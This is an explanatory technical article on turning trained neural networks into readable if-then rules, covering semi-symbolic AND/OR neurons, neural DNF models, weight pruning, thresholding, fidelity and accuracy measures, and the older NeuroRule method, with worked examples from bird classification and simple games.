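# Extracting symbolic rules from a trained neural network by pruning, fine-tuning and thresholding, and the accuracy each step costs

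## What it means to turn a trained network into rules

Rule extraction converts a trained neural network into if-then statements that a person can read. A network stores what it has learned as numbers, sometimes billions of them, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone why it gave one answer rather than another. A person can go through a short list of rules line by line and dispute it. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method to 1988 and describes a burst of papers in the 1990s, a decline, and a recent revival.

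*Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (Odense, 2019) retells a medical case that shows one reason to extract rules. A machine-learning system predicted which patients would survive, to help a hospital decide whom to discharge. It rated patients with a particularly deadly combination of symptoms as fit to go home. In the data, those patients had survived more often because staff had rushed them to emergency care. People found the mistake by inspecting the system's decisions. A good score on past cases would not have exposed it, because the same misleading pattern was present in those cases.

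### Neurons, weights and layers

A neural network consists of simple computing units called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by a *weight*, adds up the products, adds one more number called the *bias*, and passes the total through a fixed *activation function*:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the bias, f the activation function, and y the neuron's output, also called its activation. A weight with a large absolute value gives its input a strong influence on the output. A negative weight means that increasing the input tends to lower the output, and a weight of zero is equivalent to no connection.

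The networks discussed here use the activation function tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. This range suits logic because an input of 1 can stand for "true" and −1 for "false". An output above 0 counts as true. For example, a neuron might have weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. If its first input is true and its second false, the total is 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, and tanh turns this into 0.998, which is clearly true. If the inputs are swapped, the total is −2.5 and the output is −0.987, which is clearly false.

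Neurons are arranged in *layers*. The input layer holds the data, one or more hidden layers process it, and the output layer gives the answer, often with one neuron per possible class. Training starts from arbitrary weights and gradually adjusts them to reduce the error on a set of examples with known answers. Researchers hold back other examples as a validation set, for choosing settings, and a test set, for measuring how well the finished model does on data not used in training.

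### Rules and logic programs

A rule is an if-then statement whose condition lists which facts must be true and which must be false. The condition can be written using only AND, which is true when all its parts are true; OR, which is true when at least one part is true; and NOT, which swaps true and false.

Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023), in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, give a compact example. Their data came from CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs that crowd workers had annotated with attributes such as bill colour. The network did not see the photographs. For the smallest task, known as CUB-3, it received 34 attributes, each present or absent, and had to name one of three species of albatross. With nine hidden neurons and three outputs it had 34 × 9 + 9 × 3 = 333 weights. The extracted rules, put into English, are these:

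- It is a black-footed albatross if the bill is NOT black AND the wing pattern is NOT solid.
- It is a Laysan albatross if the crown is white.
- It is a sooty albatross if the bill is NOT buff AND the crown is black AND the crown is NOT white.

Six conditions replace 333 weights, and they made no errors on the test birds. The network was trained only to separate three albatross species from each other, so the rules don't define those species. The black-footed albatross rule, for example, would accept any bird with neither a black bill nor a solid wing pattern, and many other birds fit that description. The last rule also has a condition that looks superfluous to a human reader. The network receives "black crown" and "white crown" as two unrelated inputs, with no information that one usually excludes the other.

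Each species here has a single rule, but a species whose males and females look different might need two, joined by OR. For example, a bird is a mallard if its head is green, OR if its plumage is brown AND its bill is orange. A formula like this, an OR of ANDs, is in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF), and each AND is the condition of one rule. Every true-or-false function of a fixed list of facts has a DNF, because we can write each combination of facts that makes the function true as an AND, then join the ANDs with OR. The condition "at least two of a, b and c" can be written as (a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c).

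So a network whose inputs are true-or-false facts can always be written as rules, but the rules may be too long to read. The 34 bird attributes allow about 17 billion combinations, and a DNF that listed even a small part of them would be no easier to read than the weights. Odense focuses on this problem, arguing that neural and symbolic systems differ mainly in complexity and that many networks may have no readable set of rules.

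The facts can also come from the network itself instead of human annotators. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes *NeSyFOLD*, a framework that uses the activity of individual filters in a trained image network as the facts. Each filter tends to respond to one visual concept. One NeSyFOLD rule classifies a picture as a bedroom if it contains a bed and a pillow but no sink.

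A *logic program* is a set of such rules in a language that a computer can run. In Answer Set Programming (ASP) the second albatross rule is

`laysan_albatross :- has_crown_colour_white.`

where the sign `:-` means "if". The part before it is the head of the rule and the part after it the body. A comma in the body means AND, and two rules with the same head amount to an OR. Given the facts about one bird, a program called a solver works out which conclusions follow. ProbLog is a related language in which conclusions carry probabilities.

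Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, needed both ASP and ProbLog for one small game, in which a player walks along a corridor and one cell reverses the effect of "left" and "right". When the network received the number of the current cell, the extracted ASP program had two rules, which were to go left in cell 1 and right everywhere else. When the network received only whether there was a wall on each side, its input did not identify the special cell, so the best policy was to choose between left and right at random. The ProbLog rule for a cell without walls gives "left" a probability of 0.581 and "right" 0.419.

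### Reading the weights or questioning a black box

There are two main ways to get rules out of a network. Black-box methods feed it inputs, record its outputs and fit rules to those pairs, without looking inside the network. According to *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018), Craven and Shavlik introduced the approach in 1994, and Andrews and colleagues named it "pedagogical" a year later. The best-known example is TREPAN, which *Bern2Edge* (2026) describes as querying the network and building a decision tree from its outputs.

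Weight-reading, or "decompositional", methods find rules for each hidden and output neuron, then combine them into rules from input to output. El Mekkaoui and colleagues also list "eclectic" methods, which examine the hidden neurons but produce only rules from input to output.

A black-box method has the advantage of working on any model, but its rules depend on which inputs were tried. *NN2Rules* (2022), which presents a weight-reading method, argues that rules fitted to the training data are poorly suited to explaining a network's mistakes on new data, while rules taken from the parameters cover those cases too. Weight-reading methods, however, require knowledge of the architecture, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that they assume neurons have discrete outputs after training, which is not true of an ordinary network. Errors also build up in a deep network because, as Odense points out,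 an inaccurate rule for a low layer affects the rules for every layer above it.

Extraction by pruning, fine-tuning and thresholding is an unusual weight-reading method because it changes the network. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) defines extraction after training as a procedure that leaves the network unchanged and returns a symbolic approximation of it. The pruning pipeline instead alters the weights until the remaining network is a logical formula, then copies the formula out.

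The full rule list of *NN2Rules* matches its network on every input by design, so *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) is too general in claiming that any method which first trains a continuous network and then approximates it by rules leaves an irreducible gap between the two. Baugh and colleagues prove in their 2025 paper that the copying is also exact in the pruning pipeline, where a network whose weights are all 6, −6 or 0 has the same truth values as its ASP program. Any accuracy the pipeline loses must therefore be lost earlier, while the weights are changing.

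### The pipeline in outline

Cingillioglu and Russo introduced the procedure of pruning and then thresholding in *pix2rule* (2021). Baugh and colleagues added the fine-tuning stage in 2023 to handle real-world data. The later version has five stages.

1. Training fits the weights to labelled examples, in a network whose neurons each work as a soft AND or a soft OR.
2. Pruning sets a weight to zero if performance stays within a chosen tolerance without it.
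3. Fine-tuning retrains the surviving weights while the pruned ones stay at zero.
4. Thresholding turns each weight that is larger in size than some cut-off into 6 or −6, depending on its sign, and all the others into 0.
5. Read-out writes each neuron down as logic: a weight of 6 brings in the fact, −6 brings in its negation, and 0 leaves it out.

Suppose that training leaves an AND neuron with the four weights 4.1, 0.2, −0.1 and −3.6. Pruning removes the middle two. Fine-tuning might then shift the outer two to 4.4 and −3.9, and thresholding turns the row of weights into 6, 0, 0, −6. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) uses this thresholded row as its example of read-out. The row becomes "c if a₁ and not a₄", where c is the neuron's output and a₁ and a₄ are its first and fourth inputs. Thresholding discards only the difference between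 the magnitudes 4.4 and 3.9, which hardly matters. It would discard much more if the magnitudes were 4.4 and 1.2.

### Four ways to keep score

*Accuracy* is the share of test inputs answered correctly. *Fidelity* is the share for which the rules give the same answer as the network, right or wrong. People easily confuse the two, but they can differ.

Suppose a network is right on 90 of 100 test inputs, each with two possible answers. The rules agree with the network on 90 inputs, so their fidelity is 90%. On each of the other ten, exactly one of the two is right. If the network and the rules are each right on five of those, the rules also score 90 out of 100. They are then as accurate as the network but don't fully describe it, because they give a different answer on one input in ten. Rules with perfect fidelity repeat every mistake the network makes, which is useful to anyone who wants to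 study those mistakes.

Fidelity limits the gap between the accuracy of the rules and that of the network. The gap cannot exceed the share of inputs on which the two disagree. In the example, the accuracy of the rules must be between 80% and 100%.

Some tasks allow several correct labels at once. Baugh and colleagues used a set of space shuttle reports, for instance, in which one report can describe several types of anomaly. Plain accuracy flatters a model here. If a label applies to 2 reports in 100, a model that never predicts it is right about that label 98% of the time. The *F1 score* closes this loophole by combining precision (the share of the model's positive calls that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

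F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Macro F1* is the average of the F1 scores for all labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. A label that the model never correctly predicts scores 0. If two labels score 0.9 and a third scores 0, macro F1 is 0.6.

The *Jaccard score* compares the set of labels that the model predicts with the set of true labels. It is the number of labels in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them, averaged over the test inputs. In a task with one right answer, the score falls when the model predicts extra labels. Suppose the three albatross outputs for a black-footed albatross are 0.9 for black-footed, 0.6 for Laysan and −0.8 for sooty. The usual way to get an answer from a network, *arg max*, picks the largest output, which is black-footed, and the prediction scores 1. A true-or-false reading counts every output above 0 as true,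 so it labels the bird both black-footed and Laysan. One label is in both sets and two are in at least one, so the score is 0.5.

Only the stricter reading works for rules, because arg max compares graded outputs and a rule either applies or does not. A network can therefore have perfect accuracy by arg max and still contain no usable set of rules, which is why Baugh and colleagues scored their bird rules by Jaccard.

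## A neuron that works as a soft AND or OR

The bias of an ordinary neuron is one more number that training can set freely. In *pix2rule*, Cingillioglu and Russo took that freedom away. Training adjusts only the weights, and a formula computes the bias from them so that the neuron behaves like a logic gate. They call a neuron of this kind semi-symbolic. Its output is

y = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + β), with β = δ(max|w| − Σ|w|)

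Here |w| is the size of a weight regardless of its sign, max|w| is the largest size among the node's weights, and Σ|w| is the sum of all the sizes. The gate selector δ (delta) lies between −1 and 1. The node works as a soft AND at δ = 1 and as a soft OR at δ = −1. It is "soft" because its inputs and output can take any value between −1 (false) and 1 (true). An output of exactly 0 counts as false.

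A negative weight acts as a NOT. A false fact has the value −1, so with a weight of −3 it adds −3 × −1 = 3 to the total, as much as a true fact with a weight of 3. A positive weight w therefore sets the condition that its fact is true, and a negative w sets the condition that its fact is false. The total goes up by |w| if the condition is met and down by |w| if it isn't.

### Where the bias comes from

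An AND has to be true when all its conditions are met and false when even one is unmet. In an appendix to *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh and colleagues turn these two requirements into equations for the node's raw output, which is the total before tanh. The raw output should be some positive number z when every condition is met, and −z when exactly one condition, with weight wⱼ, is unmet:

Σ|w| + β = z

Σ|w| − 2|wⱼ| + β = −z

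The factor of 2 is there because the total loses the |wⱼ| that the condition would have added and then loses |wⱼ| again. Adding the two equations and solving for β gives

β = |wⱼ| − Σ|w|

If all the weights have the same size, this determines the bias. For example, with three conditions of weight 2, the bias is 2 − 6 = −4, and the raw output is 2 when all three are met and −2 when one is not. If the sizes differ, |wⱼ| depends on which condition is unmet, but the node has only one bias. The *pix2rule* formula uses the largest |wⱼ|.

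The derivation in the appendix to *pix2rule* mistakenly counts an unmet condition as contributing 0 instead of −|w|, so it arrives at |w|/2 − Σ|w|, where the first term should be |w|. The error doesn't affect the final formula, because Cingillioglu and Russo then replace |w|/2 with max|w| to account for trained weights not being equal.

An OR, conversely, is false only when every condition is unmet. The same reasoning gives a bias of the opposite sign, Σ|w| − max|w|, the value of the formula at δ = −1.

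### Half of the largest weight

With unequal weights, the node may not compute a true AND. To find out what it does compute, let U be the sum of the sizes of the weights whose conditions are unmet. The met conditions add Σ|w| − U and the unmet ones subtract U, which makes Σ|w| − 2U. Adding the AND bias leaves

raw output = max|w| − 2U

This is positive exactly when U is less than half of max|w|. So, when each input is either true or false, **an AND node fires (its output counts as true) exactly when the weights of its unmet conditions add up to less than half its largest weight**. Baugh and colleagues prove this in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, and their method for splitting a neuron into several rules depends on it.

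For an OR node, let T be the sum of the absolute weights of the conditions that are met. The raw output is 2T − max|w|, so the node fires exactly when T is more than half the largest absolute weight.

Take a node with weights 3, 1 and 1 for the facts a, b and c. Half of the largest weight is 1.5. As an AND node, it still fires if only b or only c is false, because 1 is less than 1.5, but not if both are false or if a is false. It therefore computes "a AND (b OR c)". As an OR node with the same weights, it fires if a is true or if b and c are both true, so it computes "a OR (b AND c)".

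An AND node is a true AND only if a single unmet condition makes it false, which requires every non-zero weight to be at least half the largest. For an OR node, every non-zero weight must be strictly more than half the largest, because if the only met condition has a weight of exactly half, the raw output is 0, which counts as false.

Weights far below half the largest do little harm. The AND node in the pipeline outline had weights 4.1, 0.2, −0.1 and −3.6. Its two small weights have a total magnitude of 0.3, well below half the largest weight (2.05), so they can never change the answer. The node already computes "a₁ and not a₄" before pruning.

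The difficult cases are in between. Baugh and colleagues give the example of a trained AND node with weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6. The node fires as long as the weights of its unmet conditions, ignoring sign, add up to less than 3, which is half the largest magnitude. The first and last facts must therefore be false, and at least two of the three middle conditions must be met. No single AND or OR behaves this way. The node's output is 1.000 (to three decimals) if all three middle conditions are met and 0.964 if only two are, and both count as true.

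### A stricter bias

The appendix to *Neural DNF-MT* also asks which other biases would work. Suppose that β = α − Σ|w| for some number α. The raw output is then α − 2U. For a genuine AND, α must be positive, so that the node fires when every condition is met, and less than twice the size of every non-zero weight, so that any one unmet condition switches the node off. The largest weight satisfies the second requirement only if the other weights are close enough to it in size. The smallest non-zero weight always does. That gives the stricter bias

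β = min|w| − Σ|w|

where the minimum is over the non-zero weights. The two versions give different results for the AND node with weights 3, 1 and 1:

| Unmet conditions | Raw output, max version | Raw output, min version |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 (true) | 1 (true) |
| b | 1 (true) | −1 (false) |
| c | 1 (true) | −1 (false) |
| b and c | −1 (false) | −3 (false) |
| a | −3 (false) | −5 (false) |

Thresholding can do damage under the max version, where setting all three weights to 6 turns "a AND (b OR c)" into "a AND b AND c". The min version already computes "a AND b AND c", so the same step wouldn't change it.

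Baugh and colleagues nevertheless kept the max version. They describe it as a more relaxed logic that can weigh inputs by importance, and they found it easier to train and generally more likely to converge to a solution. They left the min version to future work.

The stricter min version is harder to train, apparently because any input with a non-zero weight can make the output false on its own, however small the weight. In the node with weights 4.1, 0.2, −0.1 and −3.6, failing to meet the condition with weight −0.1 would be enough to make the output false. Even with all four conditions met, the raw output would be only 0.1. Before pruning, hardly any weight is exactly zero, so almost every input to an AND node, including the irrelevant ones, could make the output false.

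### Why the node adds instead of multiplying

Gradient descent calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the error, a quantity called the *gradient*. If a neuron's output barely responds to its inputs, almost no gradient reaches the layers before it, and they stop learning.

Fuzzy logic, which lets truth values lie anywhere between 0 and 1, offers a simpler soft AND that multiplies its inputs. Two inputs of 0.9 give 0.81, and any input of 0 gives 0. But the gradient for each input is the product of all the others, which can become very small. With 34 inputs of 0.5 each, it is 0.5³³, or about one part in nine billion. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) points out that the gradient of a two-input AND is smallest when both inputs are small, which is when the AND is most clearly false and needs the largest correction.

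Other versions of AND in fuzzy logic also have problems. The Gödel version takes the smallest input, so only that input receives any gradient. The Łukasiewicz version adds the n inputs, subtracts n − 1 and replaces a negative result with 0. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) notes that its gradient is non-zero whenever the sum of the inputs exceeds n − 1. With ten inputs, their average would have to be above 0.9 to meet this condition.

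Multiplication can still be the best of the three. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) compared them on 20 symbolic problems, and multiplication consistently did best, which the paper attributes to gradient reaching both inputs. But each AND in that system joined only two facts, so the gradient for one input shrank only by the value of the other. Cingillioglu and Russo were concerned with how multiplication behaves as the number of inputs grows.

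A semi-symbolic node adds its inputs, so one input close to false doesn't make the gradient vanish for the others. The gradient can still become tiny, though, because tanh is almost flat far from zero. For example, an AND node might have 34 inputs, as in the albatross task. If all its weights have size 0.3 and half its conditions are met, the met and unmet conditions cancel, leaving only the bias. At δ = 1 the bias is 0.3 − 10.2 = −9.9, where the slope of tanh is about 0.00000001. At δ = 0.1 the bias is −0.99 and the slope is 0.43.

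### Raising delta gradually

This is why δ starts near zero and grows during training. Baugh and colleagues warn that the model may not learn any rules if the bias starts at full strength. With a small δ, the network can first learn a useful pattern of weights, which the growing bias then pushes towards an AND or OR.

A result from image processing helps to show what the node computes along the way. Marcondes, Alves and Hashimoto (2026), in *Neural Disjunctive Normal Forms for Learning Exact Rank Filters*, reused the semi-symbolic layer to build filters that sort the pixels in a small window and pick out, say, the second smallest or the median. They proved that a node with n equal weights can compute "at least k of the n inputs are true" for any k from 1 to n, with

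δ = (2k − n − 1) / (n − 1)

The node is an AND when k = n, which gives δ = 1, and an OR when k = 1, which gives δ = −1. When δ = 0 and the number of inputs is odd, it is a majority vote.

As δ rises, an AND node requires more of its conditions to be met. With five equal weights and true-or-false inputs, it requires three at δ = 0.1, four once δ reaches 0.25, and all five once δ reaches 0.75. An OR node requires fewer as δ becomes more negative. It requires three at δ = −0.1, two below −0.25, and only one below −0.75. Both kinds of node therefore begin training as nearly the same majority vote and gradually become more different.

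With 34 equal weights the difference is much larger. At δ = 0.1 the AND node needs 19 met conditions. If each condition were met independently with probability one half, that would happen about 30% of the time. At δ = 1 the node needs all 34, which would happen about once in 17 billion tries. A node that is false on every training example provides very little signal for learning.

Cingillioglu and Russo multiplied the size of δ by 1.1 at regular intervals. They started from 0.1 on a task whose inputs were already true or false, and from 0.01 on images, where the network also had to learn the facts. Going from 0.1 to 1 takes 25 multiplications. For the corridor game, Baugh and colleagues held δ at 0.1 for the first 30 training iterations and then raised it every five iterations, so it reached full strength at around iteration 150. Raising δ can reduce accuracy, but it has to reach full strength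 because the half-of-the-largest-weight condition holds only at δ = 1 and δ = −1.

### Two layers make a neural DNF model

A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of ANDs, so a layer of AND nodes followed by a layer of OR nodes has the right structure to represent one. This pair of layers is called the *neural DNF model*. Each AND node receives all the facts, and each OR node receives the outputs of all the AND nodes. The model has one OR node for each class or label, and several OR nodes can use the same AND node.

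The mallard rule from the introduction, "green head, OR brown plumage AND orange bill", needs two AND nodes and one OR node. The first AND node has weight 6 for the green head and 0 for the other inputs. With only one non-zero weight, max|w| and Σ|w| are equal, so the bias is 0 and the node passes on the truth value of "green head". The second AND node has weight 6 for brown plumage and 6 for an orange bill, and a bias of 6 − 12 = −6. The OR node has weight 6 for each AND node and a bias of 12 − 6 = 6.

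A female mallard has brown plumage and an orange bill but no green head. The first AND node has a raw output of −6, which tanh turns into almost exactly −1. The second has 6 + 6 − 6 = 6, which becomes almost exactly 1. The OR node adds −6, 6 and its bias of 6 to get 6, so the bird counts as a mallard. If the bill were not orange, the second AND node would have 6 − 6 − 6 = −6 and the OR node would have −6 − 6 + 6 = −6, so the bird would not count as a mallard.

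An OR node can also have a negative weight, which negates a whole AND. In an example from Baugh and colleagues, an OR node has weights 0, −6 and 6 for the AND nodes c₁, c₂ and c₃, and becomes two rules, "d if not c₂" and "d if c₃". The result is still equivalent to an OR of ANDs, because "not (a AND b)" equals "(not a) OR (not b)".

The designer chooses the number of AND nodes before training, which limits how many different ANDs the model can use. Nothing else about the rules is fixed in advance. Many other systems that learn rules by gradient descent rely on human-written templates for the form a rule may take. Baugh and colleagues count the absence of templates and the built-in treatment of NOT among the model's main advantages.

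### When the network and the program agree exactly

The proof by Baugh and colleagues that read-out is exact rests on two conditions:

- Every weight is −6, 0 or 6, and each node has at least one non-zero weight.
- Every input is exactly true (1) or exactly false (−1).

The network and the program then have the same truth value on every possible input, including inputs that were not in the training data.

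In an AND node, the largest weight is 6, and U is 6k when k conditions are unmet, so the raw output is 6 − 12k. This is 6 when k is 0 and at most −6 otherwise, so the node fires exactly when every condition is met. In an OR node with m met conditions, the raw output is 12m − 6. This is −6 when m is 0 and at least 6 otherwise, so the node fires exactly when at least one condition is met.

For example, the rule "h if a and b and not c" has weights of 6, 6 and −6 and a bias of 6 − 18 = −12.

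| a | b | c | Weighted sum | Raw output | Node | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | 18 | 6 | true | true |
| true | true | true | 6 | −6 | false | false |
| true | false | false | 6 | −6 | false | false |
| false | true | false | 6 | −6 | false | false |
| true | false | true | −6 | −18 | false | false |
| false | true | true | −6 | −18 | false | false |
| false | false | false | −6 | −18 | false | false |
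| false | false | true | −18 | −30 | false | false |

The second layer's inputs are only approximately 1 and −1, because tanh(6) is about 0.99999. Baugh and colleagues either treat this as 1 or, after thresholding, replace tanh with a step function that outputs only 1 or −1. The difference is negligible in practice, because an OR node would need more than 80,000 inputs before the rounding errors could add up to the margin of 6.

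The equivalence also works in reverse, so a person can edit the rules and write them back into the network as weights. Baugh and colleagues did this with a game in which a player opens three doors along a corridor and then steps onto a goal square. They changed the ending so that in one version the player had to operate the goal from the square in front of it, and in the other the player had to stand on the goal and then operate it. An ordinary network trained on the original game failed at both versions. After a few edits to the extracted rules, the semi-symbolic network finished both in the minimum number of steps without retraining.

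The requirement that inputs be true or false matters when the facts come from another network, which may output values in between. Suppose the node in the table receives 0.5 for a, 0.5 for b and −0.5 for c. Read as true or false, these values satisfy the rule, so the program derives h. But the node's weighted sum is only 9, so its raw output is 9 − 12 = −3, which counts as false. When a network supplies the facts, Baugh and colleagues therefore round each one to 1 or −1 before pruning.

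## Pruning connections and retraining what is left

Training leaves almost no weight at exactly zero. In the albatross model every AND node has 34 inputs, so rules read from the nodes straight after training would have up to 34 conditions each, most of them irrelevant. Pruning finds the unnecessary connections and sets their weights to zero.

### Testing one weight at a time

Baugh and colleagues took the procedure over from *pix2rule* in 2023, changing mainly the performance measures. It works like this:

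1. Measure the performance of the trained model.
2. Set one weight to zero, recompute the bias of its node and measure again.
3. Keep the zero if the drop is within a tolerance ε. Otherwise restore the old weight.
4. Do the same for every other weight, first in the OR layer and then in the AND layer.
5. Delete every AND node that has lost all its inputs, together with its connections to the OR layer.

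The bias must change in step 2 because a semi-symbolic node computes it from the weights. The raw output of an AND node is the size of its largest weight minus twice the summed sizes of the weights whose conditions are unmet. Removing any weight except the largest can therefore only raise the output, which makes the node easier to satisfy, just as a rule is easier to satisfy when it loses a condition. Removing the largest weight also changes how much the others count. For example, a node with weights 3, 1 and 1 for a, b and c computes "a AND (b OR c)". If the weight for b is removed, the node fires whenever a is true. If the weight for a is removed instead, it computes "b AND c".

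Step 5 can change the network's output. An AND node with no inputs left has an output of exactly 0, but its connections still count towards the biases of the OR nodes. Suppose an OR node has a weight of 3 for one working AND node and for each of two empty ones. Its bias is 9 − 3 = 6. Even when the working node is false, the raw output is −3 + 6 = 3, so the OR node is true on every input. Deleting the empty nodes lowers the bias to 0 and the raw output to −3. Keeping them would also make the extracted rules wrong, because in ASP a rule with an empty body is always true.

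The procedure needs at least one measurement per weight, which is 333 measurements for the model of the three albatross species. The model for all 200 species in the bird collection has 112 inputs, 600 AND nodes and 200 OR nodes, so it needs at least 187,200.

### Why the OR layer comes first

An AND node affects the result only through the OR nodes that use it. Once it has lost its last connection to the OR layer, all its inputs can be removed without changing the result. The albatross model has 27 weights in the OR layer and 306 in the AND layer, and its final rules use only three of the nine AND nodes. If the pass through the OR layer disconnects the other six, 204 of the 306 AND weights can be removed together.

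Pruning in the opposite order would mean testing those 204 weights while their nodes still influenced the output. Some would be kept, and removing others would use up part of the tolerance, even though the OR pass might then discard the whole node. Baugh and colleagues also started with the OR layer in their 2025 paper on games.

The order of testing within a layer matters when several facts are interchangeable, as many of the bird attributes are. The crowd workers' annotations were noisy, so Baugh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, based on the most frequent annotation. With three species, an attribute that is present in at least one of them can follow only seven patterns, such as "present in the Laysan albatross alone". There are 34 attributes, so at least five must have identical values. If a rule needs one of those five, pruning can remove any four. Which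 one remains depends partly on the order of testing, so its presence in the rule isn't evidence that it matters more for telling the birds apart than the other four.

Pruning also has no way of finding the shortest possible rules, because it can only remove weights from the trained model, and a different combination of weights might do the same job with fewer conditions. In the bird experiments, FastLAS, a symbolic rule learner that searches directly for the shortest rules, found more compact ones than the neural pipeline, but it ran out of memory on the full set of 200 species.

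### How much a removal may change

In 2023 Baugh and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.005 for all their bird and space shuttle tasks, which is stricter for small tasks than for large ones. All birds of a species have the same attributes, so the model gets a whole species right or wrong. Adding one false label to a species halves its Jaccard score. With three species, this lowers the average score by about 0.17, far more than the tolerance allows. With 200 species, it lowers the average by only 0.0025, so removing a single connection can make the model wrong about an entire species and still be within the tolerance.

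Small accuracy losses can add up if each new score is compared with the score after the last accepted removal. A hundred removals that each lower accuracy by 0.0025 can then lower it by 0.25 in total, even though each one is within the tolerance. Comparing each new score with the original score instead keeps the total loss within the tolerance.

The 2023 paper does not specify the baseline. Pruning lowered the test score of the 200-species model by 0.033, more than six times the tolerance, and thirteen such mistakes would be enough to explain the drop. Differences between the validation and test birds are very unlikely to be the cause, since birds of the same species have the same attributes in both sets. This suggests that losses accumulated, but doesn't prove it. For example, deleting the empty AND nodes changes the biases of OR nodes, which could also have lowered the score.

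In 2025, Baugh and colleagues replaced the tolerance with two stricter tests for games. If the best play involves chance, no removal may shift the probability of any action in any state by more than 0.001 from the original policy. Because the baseline is always the original policy, the total shift stays within 0.001 however many weights are removed. If the game and the player's choices are deterministic, a removal must leave the player's course through the game unchanged. They also repeated the pruning passes until a pass removed nothing, because a weight that the model needs at first can become unnecessary after other removals.

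Comparing courses tests the rules only in the states that the player visits. One version of the corridor game has eleven cells, and cells 5 to 8 reverse the effect of "left" and "right". The player starts in cell 7 and has to reach cell 3. The extracted rules choose "right" in cells 5, 6 and 7 and "left" everywhere else, which gives the shortest route. But "left" is wrong in cell 8, because it leads to cell 9, where "left" leads back to cell 8. A player starting in either cell would go back and forth until the game ran out of steps. The route from cell 7 never enters cell 8, so testing only this route doesn't reveal the error.

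The stricter probability test covers every state, but it may leave much of the network unpruned. For a simplified blackjack game, the model started with 64 AND nodes, and one program extracted from it still had 37 rules for AND nodes and 201 more that assigned probabilities to "hit" and "stick". The test is probably not the only reason the program is so long, since blackjack is harder than walking down a corridor.

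### When a small weight matters

A common and much cheaper way to prune ordinary networks is to remove the smallest weights without measuring what each of them does. In a semi-symbolic node this can go badly wrong. Take an AND node with weights 4, 1.9 and 0.3 for the facts a, b and c. It fires when its unmet conditions weigh less than 2 in total. If a is true, these are its raw outputs with and without the smallest weight:

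| b | c | All three weights | Without the 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 4.0 (true) | 4.0 (true) |
| true | false | 3.4 (true) | 4.0 (true) |
| false | true | 0.2 (true) | 0.2 (true) |
| false | false | −0.4 (false) | 0.2 (true) |

The complete node computes "a AND (b OR c)". When a is true, a false b cannot switch the node off alone, because its weight of 1.9 is slightly too small. c, with a weight of 0.3, must be false too. Pruning c's connection, whose weight is less than a tenth of the largest, therefore removes the effect of b as well, and the node computes just "a".

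Measured pruning would detect the damage if the data contain enough cases in which a is true and both b and c are false. It would also show that in a node with only the weights 4 and 1.9, the 1.9 can be removed without reducing accuracy, even though its size alone would suggest keeping it.

### NeuroRule: from 386 links to 17

Pruning to get readable rules long predates the semi-symbolic node. In *NeuroRule*, Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995) started with an ordinary network with one hidden layer and chose which connections to prune using only the weights along each connection's path to the output.

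Their hidden neurons use tanh. The output neurons use the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which gives values between 0 and 1. Training aims to bring every output within some distance η₁ of its target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A penalty on large weights encourages unneeded ones to shrink. If w is the weight from an input to a hidden neuron and v the weight from there to an output, pruning may remove

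- the input connection if |v × w| ≤ 4η₂ for every output, and
- the output connection if |v| ≤ 4η₂,

where η₁ + η₂ must be less than 0.5.

The 4 comes from the slope of the sigmoid function, which is never more than 1/4. The inputs are 0 or 1, so removing w changes the hidden neuron's total by at most |w|. The slope of tanh is never more than 1, so the neuron's activation also changes by at most |w|. The total at the output then changes by at most |v × w|, and the output by at most a quarter of that, which is no more than η₂. An output that was within η₁ of its target is now within η₁ + η₂, which is less than 0.5, so the example stays on the correct side.

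The guarantee holds for only one removal. With η₁ = 0.3 and η₂ = 0.1, an output could be off by 0.4 after one removal and by 0.5 after two, which may change the answer. Lu and colleagues removed all the connections that met the conditions, then retrained the network so the remaining weights could make up for the accumulated shifts. If no connection met the conditions, they removed the input connection with the smallest product. They repeated this process until accuracy fell below a fixed floor, which was 90% in their experiments. A fixed floor, like a comparison with the original model, prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed.

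Their main example used 1,000 artificial records of people, each with nine attributes such as salary, age and house value. People belonged to group A if they were

- under 40 and earned 50,000 to 100,000,
- aged 40 to 59 and earned 75,000 to 125,000, or
- 60 or older and earned 25,000 to 75,000.

Everyone else was in group B. Lu and colleagues turned the attributes into 86 yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the salary was at least 50,000, and added a constant input as the bias. They report 386 links for the full network, although a network with 87 inputs, four hidden neurons and two outputs would have 4 × (87 + 2) = 356. Pruning left 17 links, seven inputs and three hidden neurons.

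Even with only 17 links, the network can't be turned into rules while its hidden neurons can take any value between −1 and 1, so Lu and colleagues grouped the activations. Their program went through the training examples one by one. An activation joined the nearest existing group if it was within 0.6 of that group's value, and otherwise started a new group. The program then replaced each activation with its group's average and checked the accuracy again. If the accuracy had fallen too far, the program would have repeated the grouping with a smaller distance.

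The three hidden neurons had three, two and three possible values, giving 18 combinations. Lu and colleagues computed the network's output for each combination and wrote rules for those that led to group A. They then worked out which inputs produced each hidden value and substituted these into the rules. They dropped one rule because it required an age both under 40 and at least 60, which is impossible. The remaining four matched the original definition of group A exactly. C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees, produced 18 rules for the same data.

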